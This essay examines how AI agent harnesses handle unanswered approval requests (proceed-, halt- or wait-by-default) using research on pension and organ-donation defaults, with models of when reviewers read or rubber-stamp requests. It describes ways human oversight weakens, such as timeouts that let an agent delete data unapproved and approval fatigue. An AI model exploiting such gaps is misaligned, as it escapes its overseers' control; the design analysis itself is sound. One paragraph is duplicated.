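# Default effects and AI approval timeouts: what happens to human oversight when silence means yes or no

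## What happens when nobody answers an AI agent's request

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, the *harness*, that turns the model's replies into actions such as running commands, editing files or changing a database. The harness carries out some actions automatically but pauses at others to send a person an *approval request*, a message asking for permission, confirmation of a plan or an answer to a question. People step away from their screens, so someone has to decide in advance what the system does when no reply comes. That decision sets the *default*, which is what happens if the person does nothing. Behavioral economists have studied defaults for decades, especially in retirement saving and organ donation, where changing the default can change the outcome for many people. It is less clear whether defaults work the same way when people don't answer an agent.

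Suppose a coding agent is moving a company's customer data to a new database. At 6 p.m. it asks for permission to delete the old customer table. Its user left ten minutes ago and will be back at nine the next morning.

Suppose the system has an *approval timeout* of thirty minutes, after which it stops waiting for a reply. Under *proceed-by-default*, the agent carries on if nobody has answered by then. It deletes the table at 6:30, and the whole migration may be finished by morning. If the table was no longer needed, the user has gained a night's work. If a monthly billing job still reads from it, the user finds out when the job fails, and recovering the data depends on the backups.

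Under *halt-by-default*, silence blocks the action. At 6:30 the harness returns a refusal, the table stays in place, and the agent either moves on to work that doesn't depend on the deletion or stops.

*Wait-for-answer* has no timeout. At nine the request is fifteen hours old and still open, and someone can still approve or reject it. The table is intact here too, so waiting protects the data as well as halting does. But halting closes the request, so someone has to raise it again, while waiting keeps it open and delays everything that depends on it until someone answers.

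### A choice of one word

Agno, a framework for building agent workflows, has an example in which a workflow prepares some data, deletes old records and writes a report. Before the deletion, it pauses and shows the message "About to delete old records. Proceed?" The field `timeout=10` gives the person ten seconds to answer, and `on_timeout` sets what happens if they don't. The value `approve` runs the deletion, `skip` moves on to the report without it, and `cancel` ends the workflow. The example uses `skip`. Changing `skip` to `approve` would turn halt-by-default into proceed-by-default, but the question on the screen would stay the same. The person learns what silence means only if the interface displays the `on_timeout` field, as the example's script does. A separate field, `on_reject`, sets what happens after an explicit no, so a developer can treat refusal and silence differently.

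Developers face defaults too. According to Agno's *Timeout* reference page, `timeout` is empty by default, so a request waits until someone answers, and `on_timeout` is set to `cancel`. Agno's *HumanReview Config* lists confirmation itself as off by default. If a developer changes nothing, the step runs without requesting confirmation. If they turn confirmation on, the step waits indefinitely for an answer, and if they also add a deadline, it halts when nobody answers in time. To make it proceed instead, they must also change `on_timeout`.

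Agno recommends `approve` where the risk is low and delay would do harm, `skip` for optional steps, and `cancel` where going ahead without review is unacceptable. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't determine which setting to use in a particular case. One Agno example cancels a production deployment after two minutes of silence, and another approves a deployment after five. Agno also checks whether the deadline has passed only when the program next tries to continue the workflow. A request with a ten-second timeout can therefore stay pending overnight, and under `approve` the program would delete the records whenever it resumes.

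Other designs offer a narrower or a wider menu:

- Veto's *human in the loop*, the documentation of a tool that checks agents' actions, has a setting with the values `block` and `allow`. It starts at `block` and comes with a warning that `allow` lets timeouts bypass approval.
- *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing agents inside companies, lets the organization choose between terminating and holding. Proceeding is not on the list.
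- *what happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026), a developer's post about a sample finance assistant, counts attempts instead of relying on a deadline. Missing or invalid input triggers another try, and when the tries run out the program denies the action, on the principle that "Silence is not consent."
- Anthropic tells developers who build on its Claude agents that a request can stay pending indefinitely, with execution paused. If the user may take longer than the program can reasonably keep running, the program can exit and pick up the saved session later.

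Waiting seems to be common in practice. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, reports that four of five harnesses tested on this point wait indefinitely. Some products proceed if nobody answers. Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, a draft proposal for an internet standard, treats it as a failure if an agent acts without approval or stalls without notifying anyone. Sato proposes freezing the session, trying a list of designated people in order, and, once the time has run out, applying a rule that someone still has to choose and configure.

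### What a default effect is

A *default effect* is the increase in how often an option is the outcome when it is the default. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) measure it as the difference in choice between people who have to opt out of an option and people who have to opt in. For approval requests, the equivalent is how much more often an action goes ahead when unanswered requests proceed by default than when they halt by default.

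Part of that difference is arithmetic. Let $r$ be the share of requests that people answer in time and $a$ the share of those answers that are approvals. The agent acts on a share $ra$ of its requests under halt-by-default and $ra + (1 - r)$ under proceed-by-default. If the rule changes nobody's behavior, the gap is $1 - r$, the share that nobody answered in time. With 100 requests, 80 answers and 72 approvals, the agent acts 72 times under the first rule and 92 times under the second.

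People may behave differently once they know the rule. If some who would have refused don't reply instead, the gap grows beyond 20. If the prospect of an automatic deletion prompts absent users to return and say no, it shrinks. The gap can also stay at 20 while far fewer people answer. Suppose the 72 people who would have said yes stop replying under proceed-by-default, because silence now gives them what they want. The agent still acts 92 times, but the number of people answering drops from 80 to 8.

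*Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes the three usual explanations for why people stay with a default. The first is effort, both physical, in responding, and mental, in deciding what one wants. The second is implied endorsement, where people read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The third is reference dependence, where people treat the default as something they already have and judge the alternative by what they would gain or lose by switching.

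Their experiments asked people to imagine that a contractor had renovated their home, installed one type of light bulb, and offered to swap it for another at no extra cost. In the first experiment, with 190 participants in the analysis, 43.8% chose the incandescent bulb when it was already installed, compared with 20.2% when the efficient fluorescent bulb was. Participants tended to list more merits of the installed bulb, and to list them earlier, and the balance of these thoughts accounted statistically for the effect. Their ratings of how easy the choice was, or of what the contractor seemed to want, did not predict whether they kept the default. This is decent evidence that the default works as a reference point, but weaker evidence against effort as an explanation, since the swap was free and imaginary.

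All three explanations can apply to the 6 p.m. request. Checking whether anything still uses the table could take half an hour of reading code, so a careful answer takes much more effort than a click. A user who sees that the request will approve itself may infer that the company considers such deletions safe, though Jachimowicz and colleagues note that this kind of inference depends on trust in whoever designed the choice. The timeout rule may also determine whether the user thinks of the table as already gone and needs a reason to keep it, or thinks of it as still there and needs a reason to delete it.

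### Active choice and the veto window

One alternative to a default is *active choice*, which requires people to decide and assigns them no outcome if they don't. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a financial company that gave new employees 30 days to hand in a form saying whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. The company still had an unpublicized default, because it treated a missing form as a no. Its human resources staff reported that only 5% of employees failed to return the form. Carroll and colleagues attributed this to reminders from the staff and to the form's being part of a packet that included legally required tax and eligibility papers.

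Compulsory choice therefore requires someone who can compel an answer, and a coding agent can't compel a user who has gone home. Wait-for-answer comes closest, because it doesn't treat silence as a yes or a final no. But the table stays where it is while the agent waits, so waiting also has a default, which is "not yet". It can also share a drawback that Carroll and colleagues see in active choice, which is that people have to make a time-consuming decision they may not be qualified to make, at a time that may not suit them.

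A *veto window* is a limited period in which a person can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. Every proceed-by-default request opens one. In the table example, the user can still save the table between 6:00 and 6:30. The idea comes from older research on automation. A ten-level scale summarized in andrewclark.super.site's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* includes a level at which the human has only a limited time to veto what the computer is about to do. The scale describes what the machine permits, not whether the human knows the window is open, and a user on the train home has little chance to use it.

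### Reading, answering for it, and catching mistakes

When choosing among the timeout rules, it matters how often the action goes ahead, whether anyone reads the request (engagement), who is accountable for the result (responsibility), and whether bad actions get caught (oversight).

A user who clicks yes at 6:01 without reading the request has given an *unread approval*. The log records a human decision and responsibility looks settled, but the agent still deletes the billing table, as it would have under a proceed-by-default rule if nobody had replied. With no reply, a halt-by-default rule would have prevented that deletion, but it would also have blocked every harmless one. A user who finds the agent stalled each morning has a good reason to switch the requests off.

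### How a timeout differs from a pension form

New employees at the company that Carroll and colleagues studied received the form once, on paper, and had a month to think and a colleague to remind them. An agent's user may receive dozens of requests in an afternoon. Sato gives an invented but recognizable scenario in which a purchasing agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes and the time the approver spends on each falls from 45 seconds to under 3. This decline in scrutiny as requests pile up is called *approval fatigue*. People also learn from how the rule treats their silence, and if ignoring many requests has done no harm, they ignore the next one more easily. An agent can also repeat a request, so the finance assistant in *what happens when nobody approves the agent* keeps one denial in force for the rest of the user's prompt.

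The length of the timeout also matters. Someone who has not returned a form after thirty days and a reminder has probably had a fair chance to do so, but someone who has not replied to an agent after ten seconds may still be reading the request. A short timeout therefore risks counting the most careful users as silent, and an agent that proceeds by default would then act without their approval.

The person may also never have seen the request. Joshi separates *watched* turns, in which someone is there to answer questions, from *unwatched* ones. People can't take a default as advice, or as a reference point, if they don't know it exists. For an unseen request, the default effect is therefore just the $1 - r$ from before, and the studies of why people stick with defaults explain little of it. Notification helps more there than any wording of the question would, and Anthropic provides a way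 to send an alert by Slack, email or push message while an agent is waiting. Joshi also warns that an answer can be applied to a request the person never saw, for example when someone types "y" to one question just as another replaces it.

A pension default also differs from a proceed-by-default timeout in who proposes it. An employee can reasonably treat an employer's pension default as advice from someone who has thought about pensions. Under proceed-by-default, the default is the agent's own proposal, so a reviewer who treats it as a recommendation is trusting an agent whose proposals somebody decided need checking. In Joshi's model of a harness, a language model's reply is "a request, not a decision"; a proceed-by-default timeout turns that request into a decision after thirty minutes. Halt-by-default doesn't have this problem, because the default comes from the developer and goes against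 the agent's proposal.

The consequences of not answering an AI agent can also be harder to reverse. An employee who didn't return the form could still join the plan the following January, but a deleted table may be unrecoverable. Carroll and colleagues also argue for active choice partly because employees need different savings rates. That reason doesn't apply to whether a billing job still reads from the old table, which is a matter of fact, not of the user's preferences.

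### One request or a standing permission

"Default" can also mean an account's permission settings, which work differently from a timeout. In the Claude tools that Anthropic documents, the harness checks deny rules, the account's permission mode and allow rules before it asks anyone for approval. If an allow rule covers the deletion, the agent never sends the 6 p.m. request, so there is no missing reply to interpret. A user can also create an allow rule while approving an action, by having the harness remember the answer and stop asking about matching actions.

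Standing permissions resemble retirement enrollment much more than timeouts do. Somebody sets them once, and they stay in force until someone takes the trouble to change them. The pension studies are therefore probably a better guide to how many users keep the default setting for automatic approval than to what happens when nobody answers the request about the table at 6:30.

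## Economic models of when people read, ignore or approve

An employee who stays with a pension default may be putting off the paperwork, or may not know which savings rate would be better. Similarly, a user who hasn't answered an AI's request to delete an old customer table may mean to deal with it later, or may not know whether the table is safe to delete. Economists have modeled both problems, and the remedies differ. Requiring an answer can stop people from putting off the decision, but it doesn't tell them which answer is right.

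### Why people put off leaving a default

Carroll and colleagues model an employee whose default savings rate is $d$ and whose best rate is $s$. Switching takes time and effort, $x$, which varies randomly between periods because some weeks are busier than others. An employee who switches moves to the best rate and, beyond $x$, loses nothing more. One who stays at the default loses $\ell = \kappa(s-d)^2$, where $\kappa$ is a constant, and faces the same choice next period with a new $x$.

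Some waiting is sensible here, since next week may be quieter. But the employee may also have *present bias*, a tendency to give extra weight to the present. In the model, today's losses count in full and all later losses are multiplied by $\beta$. There is no bias when $\beta = 1$, while at $\beta = 0.5$ a loss of 2 next week feels like a loss of 1 today.

Let $\varphi$ be the total loss the employee can expect, measured without the bias. The employee switches when $x$ is below a cutoff $x^* = \beta(\ell + \varphi)$, and the expected loss satisfies

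$$\varphi = P(x<x^*)\,E(x \mid x<x^*) + P(x>x^*)\,(\ell+\varphi).$$

The first term covers switching now, and the second covers losing $\ell$ and starting again. The table below solves these equations for switching costs spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.75, a range Carroll and colleagues use in their graphs. Anyone forced to choose at once incurs the average switching cost of 1.00.

| Loss per period of delay, $\ell$ | Expected total loss, no bias ($\beta = 1$) | Expected total loss, strong bias ($\beta = 0.5$) |
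|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The unbiased employee never does worse than 1.00, so forcing a choice can't help them. The biased employee does worse than 1.00 in the middle rows, where the default is bad enough to hurt them but not to make them act. They would be better off with a worse default, because at $\ell = 2.5$ they switch immediately and stop losing money to delay.

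This hump in the losses is the case for forced choice. Carroll and colleagues ask what a well-meaning employer should do if it knows how much employees' best savings rates vary but not which rate suits whom. If the bias is mild and best rates are close together, a default in the middle suits nearly everyone. If the bias is mild but the rates are spread out, the employer does better with a default toward one end, which pushes people far from it to act and lets those nearby wait for a quiet week. As the bias gets stronger, more people fall in the hump under any default. Forced choice then does better than any default if best rates vary enough, and below some level of $\beta$ it does better however little they vary.

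The result depends on employees knowing their own best savings rate. Carroll and colleagues think they roughly do, because workers in one survey named an ideal rate of 14% on average, close to what many financial experts would recommend. They don't think employees know which funds are best for them, and for that decision they prefer a well-chosen default to a forced choice.

They also checked whether people had simply forgotten to enroll. A survey about retirement saving went to 1,503 employees at another company who hadn't joined their plan. Of the 123 who answered, and so had thought about the plan, 3.3% enrolled in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer. The sample is small, and people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, but a reminder doesn't seem to have been enough. By contrast, participation rose by 10 to 25 percentage points when employers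 offered a simpler way to enroll, such as a postage-paid card with the savings rate and funds already filled in.

The procrastination model carries over poorly to approval timeouts, because people can procrastinate only if they can still act later, and a timeout removes that option. Once the agent has deleted the database table at 6:30, it is too late for the user to object. The model fits wait-for-answer better, because an open request can do a little harm every hour. A request that holds up the whole migration resembles the bottom row of the table, and the user will probably answer it as soon as they see it. One that holds up an optional cleanup could sit for days. The model also fits standing permissions, because the user can always put off fixing a bad setting until tomorrow.

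### Costly information and slippery defaults

The user deciding about the customer table can click easily but doesn't yet know the right answer. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, build a theory of defaults around this distinction. *Mechanical costs* are the effort of switching, such as filling in a form or pressing a button. *Information costs* are the effort of finding out whether switching is a good idea. Economists had tended to add the two together and conclude that both make people more likely to keep the default. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that high information costs can make people less likely to keep it, because they can switch without finding out whether they should.

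In their example, people choose between two arrangements, Low and High. Low is worth 0 to everyone. For 40% of people, High is worth 20, and for the other 60% it is worth −10, so its average value is 2. Nobody knows at first which group they are in. Anyone who leaves the default loses 1.

Suppose the default is Low and finding out costs 3. Everyone finds out, and the 40% who benefit from High switch to it. If finding out costs 10 instead, nobody does, but everyone switches because High is still worth 2 on average, more than the switching cost of 1. Raising the cost of information has increased the share who leave the default from 40% to 100%. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call this *uninformed opt-out* and describe such a default as "slippery."

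The default also affects how much information is worth to people. Under the Low default, an informed person can expect $0.4 \times (20 - 1) = 7.6$ and an uninformed one $2 - 1 = 1$, so information is worth 6.6. Under the High default, an informed person can expect $0.4 \times 20 - 0.6 \times 1 = 7.4$ and an uninformed one 2, so information is worth 5.4. People therefore investigate under Low but not under High if investigating costs between 5.4 and 6.6. If it costs more than 5.6, they would do better staying uninformed under High than investigating under Low. The difference in information's value comes entirely from the switching cost, without which information would be worth 6 under both defaults.

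Their main case is bank overdrafts in the United States. Until 2010, banks could automatically enroll customers in a service that let debit card payments go through on an empty account, for a fee of 30 to 35 dollars each time. The Federal Reserve then reversed the default, requiring customers to sign up. It hoped to protect the 8% of customers who overdrew more than ten times a year and paid 74% of the fees. But 45% of frequent overdrafters signed up anyway. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think most of them were uninformed and encouraged by banks that advertised "protection" and said little about the fees. The 45% figure alone doesn't prove this, because someone who has paid the fee a dozen times knows a lot about it, and Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that some customers may have chosen from experience.

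A website's request for consent to collect data is closer to an agent's approval request. Where the law bars the site from collecting certain data without consent, doing nothing keeps that data private. Agreeing takes one click and understanding the privacy policy takes much longer, so most people agree without reading it.

When the default is to halt, someone who approves an action without reading the prompt is also opting out of the default uninformed. Even someone who reads the prompt may struggle to tell whether the action is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts tend to show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

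*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts tend to show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

### A model of reading an approval request

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. It adapts the formal version of Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's theory to approval requests, replacing Low with halting and High with proceeding.

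A request is harmful with probability $p$. A good action is worth $V$ if it goes ahead, a harmful one is worth $-L$, and an action that doesn't happen is worth 0. Reading reduces the payoff by $c$ and always reveals whether the request is harmful. A click reduces the payoff by $k$.

Under proceed-by-default, a person who ignores the request gets $(1-p)V - pL$. A person who reads it lets good actions through by staying silent and clicks only to stop harmful ones, which gives $(1-p)V - pk - c$. Subtracting the first from the second, reading beats ignoring when

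$$p(L-k) > c.$$

Under halt-by-default, unread approval gives $(1-p)V - pL - k$. A reader clicks only for good actions and gets $(1-p)(V-k) - c$. Reading beats unread approval when

$$p(L+k) > c.$$

There is a third option under halt-by-default, which is to ignore the request and get 0. Reading beats that when $(1-p)(V-k) > c$.

Now let one request in a hundred be harmful ($p = 0.01$), with $V = 20$, $c = 15$ and $k = 1$.

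| Rule and response | $L = 1{,}000$ | $L = 2{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed-by-default, ignore | **9.8** | −0.2 |
| Proceed-by-default, read | 4.79 | **4.79** |
| Halt-by-default, approve unread | **8.8** | −1.2 |
| Halt-by-default, read | 3.81 | **3.81** |
| Halt-by-default, ignore | 0 | 0 |

With $L = 1{,}000$, nobody reads under either rule, because reading costs 15 and prevents an expected loss of only about 10. The harmful request goes ahead either way, and halt-by-default adds only a click and a record of human approval. With $L = 2{,}000$, reading prevents an expected loss of about 20, so a person who is present reads under both rules.

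For these numbers, the rule changes whether a present person reads only if $L$ is between 1,499 and 1,501. Other numbers can widen the gap between the rules a little. If reading costs 19 and $L$ is 2,000, a present person reads the request under proceed-by-default but ignores it under halt-by-default, where silence is safe and reading is not worth the cost. Even so, the highest reading cost a person would accept never differs between the two rules by more than $2k$, the cost of two clicks.

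When the person is absent, the timeout rule decides what happens to the request. The request is worth 0 if the agent halts. If the agent proceeds, the request is worth 9.8 when $L = 1{,}000$ and −0.2 when $L = 2{,}000$. Proceeding is better on average when $L$ is below 1,980. When $L$ is between 1,501 and 1,980, the request is worth reading if someone is there, but letting it through is better than blocking it if nobody is.

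Rare, large harms can quickly make proceed-by-default the worse rule. Suppose that nobody is present for 20 of 100 requests, and that $L = 5{,}000$. On the other 80 requests, people read under both rules, and proceed-by-default saves them about 78 in clicks. It loses 604 on the 20 unattended requests.

The model also predicts that forced choice will do little to make people read. If a person must click yes or no, the click takes the same effort either way, so reading beats unread approval when $pL > c$, which is almost the same condition as before. Forcing an answer removes delay, which is the problem in Carroll and colleagues' model, but people can still answer without reading.

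Making approval take more effort doesn't help much either. With $L = 1{,}000$, raising the effort of a click from 1 to 12 means that approving without reading is no longer worthwhile, but the person then ignores the request instead of reading it. Reducing the effort of reading from 15 to 5, perhaps by showing which programs still use the table, makes reading worthwhile under both rules.

Formal models of AI oversight lead to similar conditions. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses whether to act or ask, and a person chooses whether to trust or oversee. Asking is worthwhile at steps where the expected harm exceeds the burden of the interaction. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) uses the same choices. When the agent asks and the person trusts in that game, the action that runs is the same one that would have run if the agent hadn't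 asked, which corresponds to unread approval.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a reason to review some requests even when the expected harm from each one alone doesn't justify it. In its conceptual model, if errors don't spread, the best policy is to review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of review, and otherwise to review none. If an unreviewed mistake feeds into later actions, the best policy can be to review only some actions. In one example, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, it is best to review about a fifth of them. The table above treats each request as separate, so it understates the value of reading requests when an agent builds on its own earlier work.

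### Habit, misjudged risk, trust and blame

The model assumes a reviewer who weighs each request afresh, without approval fatigue. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar expect forced choice to lose its power to make people think if designers use it too often, and they note that people with many decisions must divide their attention among them. Records of the same reviewers over time can show that scrutiny fell, but the reason is harder to establish. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of human review of agents' code, considers whether reviewers approve more because they have learned to trust the agent, because they are overloaded or because they have stopped looking closely. It favors the last explanation, since reviewers also commented less as they approved more, but it can't rule out that some of the drop in scrutiny was rational. Laboratory experiments can separate these explanations better because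 researchers can hold the error rate and workload fixed.

People may also misjudge $p$. A reviewer who believes that one request in 500 is harmful, when the true rate is one in 100, sees no reason to read at $L = 2{,}000$. They expect unread approval to be worth about 15, but it is actually worth −1.2. Mistaken beliefs can even reverse which default encourages people to investigate. In Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's example, if people think that 80% of them would be worse off with High, information seems worth 3.8 under Low and 4.2 under High. The best evidence on misjudged risk comes from experiments in which researchers plant harmful requests, because they then know the true rate, which can seldom be learned from approval logs.

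If people read the default as a recommendation, their trust in the proposer also changes the $p$ they have in mind. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar compare two field experiments that asked conference attendees to pay to offset the carbon emissions from their travel. Across conferences in various disciplines, making a 10-euro payment the default raised participation from 62% to 81%. At a conference of environmental economists, the default made no statistically significant difference. Their explanation is that people who already know the subject learn less from the default, which is plausible, although the two groups surely differed in other ways. Simulator experiments, in which a machine proposes an action to a trained operator, more closely resemble an agent's request for approval.

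Blame could change the model's main result. So far $L$ has been the same whether the reviewer clicked yes or stayed silent, but reviewers may care more about the part of the harm that others will blame them for. Suppose $L$ is 2,000 if the reviewer approved a harmful action and 1,000 if they let a timeout pass. They would then read the request under halt-by-default and ignore it under proceed-by-default, however little effort a click takes. Evidence on whether people judge silence more leniently has to come from experiments on blame and from the law.

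## Natural experiments in retirement saving and organ donation

Models can explain why someone might leave a default alone, but retirement plans and organ donor registers provide better evidence of how many people do so, and for how long. Employers and governments sometimes change a default on a fixed date, which lets researchers compare people who joined just before the date with people who joined just after it. This is called a *natural experiment* because, although nobody assigned the two groups at random, people mostly didn't choose which side of the date they fell on.

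### A company that enrolled its new hires

In April 1998 a large American company began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a workplace retirement account that employees pay into from their salary, often with a matching payment from the employer. Employees hired earlier had to sign up. New employees who did nothing paid 3% of their salary into a money market fund, a safe investment with low returns, but they could change the rate, switch funds or leave the plan at any time.

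Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired in the year before their company introduced automatic 401(k) enrollment with those hired in the year after. Participation was 49% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one.

The new default also moved people toward the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination few employees hired before the change had picked. Nearly two-thirds of automatically enrolled workers had changed nothing three to fifteen months after joining, according to NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

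They also saw a danger that automatic enrollment might keep someone at 3% who would otherwise have signed up at 6%, because the paperwork was already done. Econlib quotes their warning, based on simulations, that after only a few years a company's employees could have lower total savings under automatic enrollment than under a plan that required an active decision.

At the company that made new hires hand in a yes-or-no form, employees had to respond but had no default savings rate to settle on. Carroll and colleagues found that this requirement raised initial enrollment by 28 percentage points over the ordinary sign-up procedure. Three months after hiring, employees' savings rates had reached a distribution that would have taken thirty months under ordinary sign-up. Not enrolling under the ordinary procedure was therefore often a delay rather than a refusal, and the form got many employees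 to enroll sooner than they otherwise would have.

That is a reason to be cautious about reading silence as a no. A user who hasn't answered an agent's request by the timeout may have no objection.

### How much of the effect lasts

Most of the early pension studies covered the first year or so, among people who were still at the company. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) tracked savings for longer. Several of them had helped establish the early results, so the paper partly corrects their own work.

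The study covered nine companies that changed their retirement plans between 2005 and 2011. Four introduced automatic enrollment, two added *auto-escalation* to plans that already had automatic enrollment, and three introduced both at once. Auto-escalation raises an employee's savings rate by 1% of income each year unless the employee objects. The study compared 62,430 people hired in the year after a change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

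For each person, Choi and colleagues calculated how much money would still be in the retirement system after that person left the company, assuming investments earned a constant 5% a year. They then converted the amount into the steady savings rate that would have produced it, so that someone who stayed four months could be compared with someone who stayed ten years. Averaged over the nine companies, this fuller calculation gave an increase of 0.6% of income, compared with 2.6% under the older method.

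PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication for people who run retirement plans, reported the steps that Laibson gave for automatic enrollment by itself:

| What the estimate takes into account | Increase in savings rate (% of income) |
|---|---|
| First-year contributions, assumed to continue | 2.2 |
| Contributions over five years | 1.84 |
| Also, employer money lost by leaving early | 1.48 |
| Also, money cashed out on leaving | 0.63 |

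The first drop occurs because employees who had to sign up themselves did so late, but then raised their savings rates faster than those enrolled by default. The second occurs because many employees left before they fully owned their employer's matching payments, which fully *vest* only after an employee has stayed for some years.

The last and largest drop also involves a default. When someone left the job with less than $1,000 in the account, the employer could close it and mail a check unless the person gave instructions to move the money to another retirement account. Nearly all the money in those accounts left the retirement system. Just above $1,000, where the employer could no longer do this, about half did. People with $950 and people with $1,050 are unlikely to differ much in how they feel about retirement, so the rule probably explains most of that gap. Automatic enrollment had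 also created many small accounts, so many employees may not have made a decision either when the money went in or when it came out.

The same thing can happen to the customer table from the 6 p.m. request. If nobody has answered by 6:30, halt-by-default leaves the table in place. But if a scheduled cleanup deletes unused tables at midnight unless someone has marked them as needed, the table will still be gone by morning. Whoever sets a timeout rule has to check which other rules take effect when nobody responds.

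A default can have a large effect on participation but a small effect on how much people save. At one of the nine companies, participation four months after hiring was 72 percentage points higher among employees subject to automatic enrollment. But the default contribution rate was only 2% of income, so total contributions, including the employer's match, were higher by just 1.6% of income. About a fifth of the new hires had left before automatic enrollment could affect them.

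Auto-escalation had an even smaller effect. Earlier research had suggested that about 85% of employees would accept it as a default, but in most of the plans behind that figure, researchers could see only who had opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contribution rates went up and found that, across 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Many of those who accepted would have raised their rates about as quickly without auto-escalation. Acceptance was higher, at 60 to 63%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Using those figures makes the estimated effect larger, but still well below what the older method implied.

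The 0.6% figure is tentative because it comes from only nine companies and assumes that people who leave join an employer with the same plan and behave the same way there. Employees who cash out between jobs may also need the money, and Choi and colleagues don't try to judge whether people ended up better off. Still, at the four companies that introduced automatic enrollment alone, the effect was about a fifth of what earlier hires were saving.

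*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger set of records, from more than 100 American plans and a representative panel of British workers. The gains from default enrollment visible after 12 months had faded to a modest average increase by 36 months. An earlier version of the paper (Choukhmane, 2019) found that in 34 companies, the typical employee who had to sign up had contributed as much in total after three years as the typical employee enrolled by default. Someone who saves nothing in the first year can catch up with someone who saves 3% in both years by saving 6% in the second. But among people who save little, at the 25th percentile, those who had to sign up were still behind after three years.

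In a 2024 research review, Reuter also concludes that the effects are smaller in the long run than in the short run, and notes that workers financed some of the extra saving with debt.

With AI agents, responding late reduces the effect of halt-by-default much more than that of proceed-by-default. A user who comes back at nine can still approve a deletion that was halted overnight, but may not be able to reverse one that went ahead.

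### Bad defaults and unnoticed ones

Some people leave a default that suits them badly. Choukhmane's *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* covers 101 plans that raised their default savings rate. When the rate went up by 3 percentage points, participation fell by about 1.5 points, and more people chose a rate below the old default. We would expect this if leaving a default takes a fixed amount of effort. An employee who wants to save 1% may accept a default of 3% rather than fill in a form, but will fill it in and choose 1% if the default is 6%.

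Two rival explanations predict the opposite. If employees had treated the default as a reference point or an anchor, a higher default should have led them to choose higher rates, and fewer should have chosen the lowest ones. The result fits poorly with the light bulb experiments by Dinner and colleagues, but participants in those experiments made a free, hypothetical swap, while the employees had to fill in forms and stood to lose pay. An approval request that takes work to check is closer to the employees' situation.

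*Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* is about a default that was probably wrong for nearly everyone, since the employer matched only contributions above 12%. A quarter of employees were still on it after a year, and their average income was about a third lower than one would expect from their savings rate. The people who stayed at the default may have been those least able to afford it.

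A default's effect also depends on whether people know about it. When Germany began automatically enrolling low-income employees in its public pension system, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter found in *Opt-in or Opt-out?* that participation rose by 23 percentage points, even though most people opted out. The effect was stronger among people who didn't know whether they were enrolled. Similarly, an obviously bad timeout rule may provoke users into answering, but only if they have noticed it.

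### Moving to a different default

A default can also affect what people do after it no longer applies. Britain introduced automatic enrollment in stages, starting with the largest employers, so for some years a worker could move from a company that had to enroll its staff to one that didn't. In the *Online Appendix*, workers who made that move were 12.8 percentage points less likely to join the new employer's plan than people who joined the same employer from a company the law didn't yet cover. This difference did not appear when the new employer also enrolled people automatically.

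Choukhmane attributes the drop mostly to the savings these workers had already built up, which gave them less reason to save more. They may also have expected the new employer to enroll them. The drop was larger at employers that were due to start automatic enrollment within a year, which fits the second explanation, but the estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive.

Although defaults can lead people to do less for themselves in some settings, they can build a habit in others. In an experiment in Afghanistan, described in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani randomly assigned employees to versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as matching half of what they saved. Employees enrolled by default were also more likely to choose to save after the study ended.

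Users of AI agents change tools much more often than most people change jobs. Someone used to a tool that halts when a request goes unanswered may go home at six believing that an unanswered deletion request is harmless, when the new tool will carry it out at 6:30. The British result doesn't show that people make this mistake, but it is a reason to display the timeout rule with each request instead of relying on users to remember which tool they are using.

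### Who counts as an organ donor

Under an *opt-in* system for organ donation, people are donors only if they have said so. Under *opt-out*, also called *presumed consent*, the law treats them as donors unless they have objected. Johnson and Goldstein (2003) point out in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* that every policy needs a rule for people who do nothing, and that either rule will misclassify some of them. Opt-in misses willing donors who never registered, while opt-out includes people who didn't want to donate but never objected.

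Johnson and Goldstein tested the effect of the default with an online experiment. Some respondents imagined that they had moved to a state where the default was not to be a donor, others imagined that the default was to be one, and a third group had to choose with no default. Respondents could change the default answer with one click. About 42% agreed to donate under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default. The last two did not differ significantly, so the opt-in default was the one that moved people away from what they chose when asked directly. The question was hypothetical, though, and the answers did not affect whether respondents became donors.

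The second part of the paper compared European countries. In Denmark, which had an opt-in system, about 4% of people counted as consenting to organ donation, compared with about 86% in Sweden, which had an opt-out system.

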